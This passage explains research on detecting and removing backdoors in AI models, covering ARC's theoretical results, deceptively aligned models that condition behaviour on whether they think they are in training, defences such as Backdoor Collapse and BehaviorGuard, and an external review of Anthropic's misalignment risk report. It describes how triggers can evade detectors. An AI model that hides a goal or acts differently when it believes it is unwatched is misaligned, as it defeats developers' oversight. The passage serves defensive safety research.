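The order of the steps matters too. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on the rest. If attackers knew the trigger before choosing f, they could pick an original that answers 1 on the trigger and a backdoored function that answers 1 somewhere else. The backdoor would then change the answer on the trigger from the rare 1 to the usual 0, and the defender could only guess.

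### Flexible classes and rare triggers

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, one class contains the functions that output 1 if a number is above some threshold and 0 if it is below. For any single number, some thresholds give 1 and others give 0. But no threshold gives 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger, so the VC dimension of this class is 1. For a neural network, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

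Backdoors in threshold functions are easy to catch. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To change the answer on x*, the attacker has to move the threshold past it, which changes the answer on every input between the old threshold and the new one. The attacker may change the answer on at most a share ε of inputs, so x* must lie within ε of the new threshold. A defender who flags every input that close to the threshold catches every permitted backdoor and raises a false alarm on at most a share 2ε of ordinary inputs.

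A very flexible class makes a backdoor easier to hide. If the class can produce every pattern of answers on some set of d inputs, the attacker can make those the only inputs in D and change only the answer on x*. Then ε is 1/d, and the altered function looks as normal as any other in the class.

Christiano and colleagues proved that these examples reflect a general rule. If d is the VC dimension and the defender has unlimited computing power, the best probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

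max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The defender can be nearly certain of winning only if ε is small compared with 1/d. For a network with a billion parameters, the original and backdoored versions would have to differ on far fewer than one input in a billion.

This means that rarer triggers are easier to catch, even though they are harder to find in ordinary testing. When a function class has limited flexibility, only an unusual function in it can make an exception for a tiny share of inputs, and the defender can exploit that.

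### Distillation and voting

The proof uses a strategy ARC calls "distillation plus ensembling". The defender draws a sample of inputs, records the suspect function's answers and trains a new function, called a student, to predict them. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples, then takes a majority vote of the students on the input being checked. If the vote differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender flags the input as a trigger.

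Each sample must be large enough to teach the student how the function normally behaves, but small enough that it will probably contain no inputs on which f and f* differ. With about 1/(5ε) inputs, the chance of including any such input is at most one in five. A student that sees none of them is in effect learning from the original function.

For example, if d is a million and ε is one in a billion, each student learns from about 200 million inputs. When its sample is clean, a student predicts wrongly at most 0.5% of the time, and with enough students the defender wins at least about 98.5% of games. Together, the students need more inputs than ordinary testing would, but the defender only has to compare the suspect function with its students, while testers have to know what good behaviour looks like on each input.

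The exact learning method in the proof is far too slow to run on anything large. Christiano and colleagues also showed that any class of functions with a fast learning algorithm has a fast defence, provided that ε is small enough.

A defence can sometimes be much faster than learning. A decision tree reaches an answer by asking yes-or-no questions about the input, and on uniformly random inputs each question halves the share of inputs that remain. Suppose two trees, f and f*, have at most 1,000 possible endpoints each and differ on at most one input in a trillion. At least one of them must then ask 20 or more questions on the trigger, since otherwise they would differ on more inputs than that. But a tree of this size asks that many questions on fewer than 0.1% of random inputs. The defender can therefore count the questions and flag the input if there are 20 or more.

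This defence examines how the function reaches its answer and never runs it on another input. Christiano and colleagues call such defences "mechanistic" and would like to find more of them. For logical formulas, the obvious approach of checking whether any step in the calculation receives an unusual combination of values doesn't always work. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every step receives each combination fairly often on random inputs.

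For more powerful classes, such as logic circuits, Christiano and colleagues proved under certain cryptographic assumptions that an attacker can change a circuit's answer on one input so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. The proof uses obfuscation, which scrambles circuits so that nobody can feasibly tell apart two that behave identically. A defender with unlimited computing power would still win, because the trigger is so rare. According to ARC, logic circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks, so the result matters for AI even though ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a precise construction.

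In this proof, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily detect the backdoor. ARC sees this as a hopeful sign for detecting deceptive alignment, because developers can observe the whole training process as well as the finished model.

### When the trigger depends on the model's own reasoning

The result about VC dimension seems at first to favour developers, because the defender can win when ε is small compared with 1/d. ARC considers this a reasonable assumption, since training would probably remove the deception if a deceptive model differed from a cooperative one on many training inputs.

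However, the winning strategy works because the trigger is random. A student that never saw x* has not learned an exception for it, so it predicts the original answer. A trigger can instead depend on a model's own reasoning about whether it is in training. A student that learned the same goal and the same facts about training could then reach the same conclusion on an input it had never seen. If most students did so, their answers would match the suspect model's and the defender would flag nothing.

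Students might well learn the same goal, and so might a model retrained from scratch. Choosing a simpler or more typical model might not help either. ARC notes that one of the main worries about deceptive alignment is that such choices would favour it, for instance because reasoning about consequences is a more general strategy than following many separate rules.

A defence that works in the game therefore protects against an attacker who has to make an arbitrary input the trigger, but a model with a hidden goal may develop its own trigger. Christiano and colleagues think a mechanistic defence might transfer better to that case. A detector that could identify the process by which a model determines whether it is in training would work even if the model had developed its own trigger. Nobody has yet built such a detector for a large model.

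### Removing unknown backdoors from language models

Experimental defences have no comparable guarantees, but researchers can try them on real language models. The method in *Backdoor Collapse* removes an unknown backdoor by first adding two known ones. The defender trains the suspect model to give a fixed, harmless response to two new triggers, and makes the model's internal activity on the two triggers more similar. The unknown trigger then tends to produce activity similar to that of the known triggers in the last layer, apparently because the new response overwrites the old one. Finally, the defender trains the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear, which largely removes the unknown backdoor too.

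The researchers tested the method on models that classify text as positive or negative. They planted triggers that were a word, a sentence or a paragraph long. The table shows how often the planted triggers worked, averaged over the three lengths.

| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean data | Adding and removing known backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
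| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 94–95%. Fine-tuning on clean data did little for two of the three models, perhaps because none of the clean examples contained the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues similarly found that training on good examples could leave misalignment that appeared only in certain contexts.

The method can work even if the backdoor has no coherent objective. It worked on triggers that produced fixed responses and on triggers that made a model give harmful answers, which take more skill to produce. In a small test with 26 examples, it also removed backdoors whose harmful output began only after the model had started to refuse.

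All of these triggers were pieces of text, like the ones the defender added. It isn't clear that overwriting would work if the trigger were a conclusion the model had drawn from several facts. The researchers could measure their success only because they knew the trigger. Somebody defending a real model could carry out both stages and still not know whether they had worked, or whether the model had ever had a backdoor.

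### Watching agents act

Agents give a defender more to observe, because they produce a sequence of actions. *BehaviorGuard*, the defence by Yu and colleagues, compares the probabilities that an agent assigns to its possible actions with their usual values. At step t, the simplest version calculates

Bₜ = ½ Σₖ ((pₜ,ₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²,

where pₜ,ₖ is the probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are the average and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. If the score stays unusually high for five steps in a row, the defence starts to replace the agent's actions, with probability one half each time, with actions that were typical at the same point in normal runs. It needs neither the trigger nor any retraining.

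The table gives average scores for two video games and win rates for two of the physical games from *BACKDOORL*.

| Game | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| Race (ants) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% |

The defence restored performance to roughly its normal level in every case, although Breakout scores vary so much that the apparent improvement there means little. It worked more consistently against backdoors that made the agent aim for particular actions than against ones that made it act at random, because a lasting change is easier to recognise than scattered mistakes. A coherent second objective may therefore make a backdoor easier for this defence to counter, but the defence also works without one.

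Replacing actions may work less well when an agent's surroundings change. The defence selects a typical action for the time step, whatever the agent's situation. In Yang's grid, where the holes move in every episode, a typical action for step 12 could send the agent into a hole. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may need new baseline data when the agent faces new opponents, and they have not yet tested it against attackers who know how it works.

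*PolicyGuard*, by Guo and Huang, fits a statistical model to the agent's behaviour in a clean environment, then measures how uncertain that model is about each new combination of situation and action. The method doesn't need access to the agent's internal parameters. Across seven games, its average AUROC was about 0.86, both for triggers in the agent's view and for triggers in an opponent's behaviour, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered step looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

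To be detected, the triggered behaviour only has to be unfamiliar; it needn't serve any goal. The robot experiments in *TMT* suggest that skilful behaviour may be harder to detect if it resembles the agent's normal work.

False alarms are a further problem when triggers are rare. Yu and colleagues set their alarm for whole runs so that 5% of clean runs trip it. If an alarm like this caught 90% of triggered runs, and one run in 10,000 contained a trigger, only about one alarm in 560 would be genuine. That might be acceptable if an alarm only makes an agent play a little more cautiously, but not if someone has to investigate each one.

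### Training in one setting and behaviour in another

Developers who haven't found the trigger for a conditional policy might hope to remove the policy by training the model in the settings they can observe and relying on the effects to spread. Researchers tested this in 2026, mostly with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. They chose pairs of behaviours that look the same in training but differ elsewhere, trained the model, and checked which behaviour it showed outside the training setting.

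In one experiment, every prompt had a tag that specified the language of the answer, and the model initially obeyed it. The researchers then trained the model on English answers to prompts with an English tag, which fit both "obey the tag" and "always answer in English". Afterwards, the model answered in English even when the tag specified Spanish. In another experiment, they trained the model on correct answers to maths problems, with prompts that asked for a correct answer. It then solved problems correctly even when the prompt told it to make a mistake.

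So training can sometimes turn a conditional policy into an unconditional one even if it never includes the other condition. The researchers trained the model on another model's answers, but that other model also obeyed such instructions, so the trained model was not just copying its teacher's behaviour in the other setting. Training on the model's own answers and reinforcement learning had similar effects in fewer cases.

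The effect was particularly common when a prompt stated two rules and a flag selected one of them. If the flag never changed in training, the model usually stopped responding to it. Many training methods shrink parameters slightly at every step to keep them small, which may help explain this. Suppose part of a model's output is w × c, where w is a parameter and c is the flag, which is 0 throughout training. The value of w then doesn't affect the loss, so nothing counteracts the shrinking. If each step reduces w by 0.1%, less than 1% of it remains after 5,000 steps, and the model barely reacts when c becomes 1. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model's other unused abilities should have faded too, and mostly they did not.

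More varied training made the effect much less common. A model trained with tags for English, French or German had to keep using the tags, and it still followed a Spanish tag afterwards. But small details also mattered in unpredictable ways. A model trained to mention plants kept doing so when told to mention animals, while one trained to mention elephants still switched to cats when told to. Training on Spanish answers did not make the model ignore an English tag.

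One reader objected that training of this kind often makes models generally worse at following instructions, so the spread might just be a result of that damage. The researchers responded by counting only models that kept at least 90% of their original scores on harder tests of mathematics and instruction-following, as well as general knowledge. The spread still occurred in these models, and training on the model's own answers looked more effective than before.

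These results are encouraging for removing simple backdoors, especially because the effect was no less common in larger models. But the conditional behaviour came from instructions written openly in the prompt, and the models had no hidden goal to protect. The researchers also warn that a condition may be unusually easy to train away if only a few tokens distinguish the two settings. Many planted backdoors have this kind of trigger, so success at removing them could lead researchers to overestimate how easily training would remove a goal that depends on the model's view of its whole situation.

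### Assessing a model with unknown triggers

Developers have to decide whether to use a model even though none of these methods can rule out an unknown trigger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment that appears across all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For misalignment that depends on the context, its main claims are that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

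METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers thought the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".
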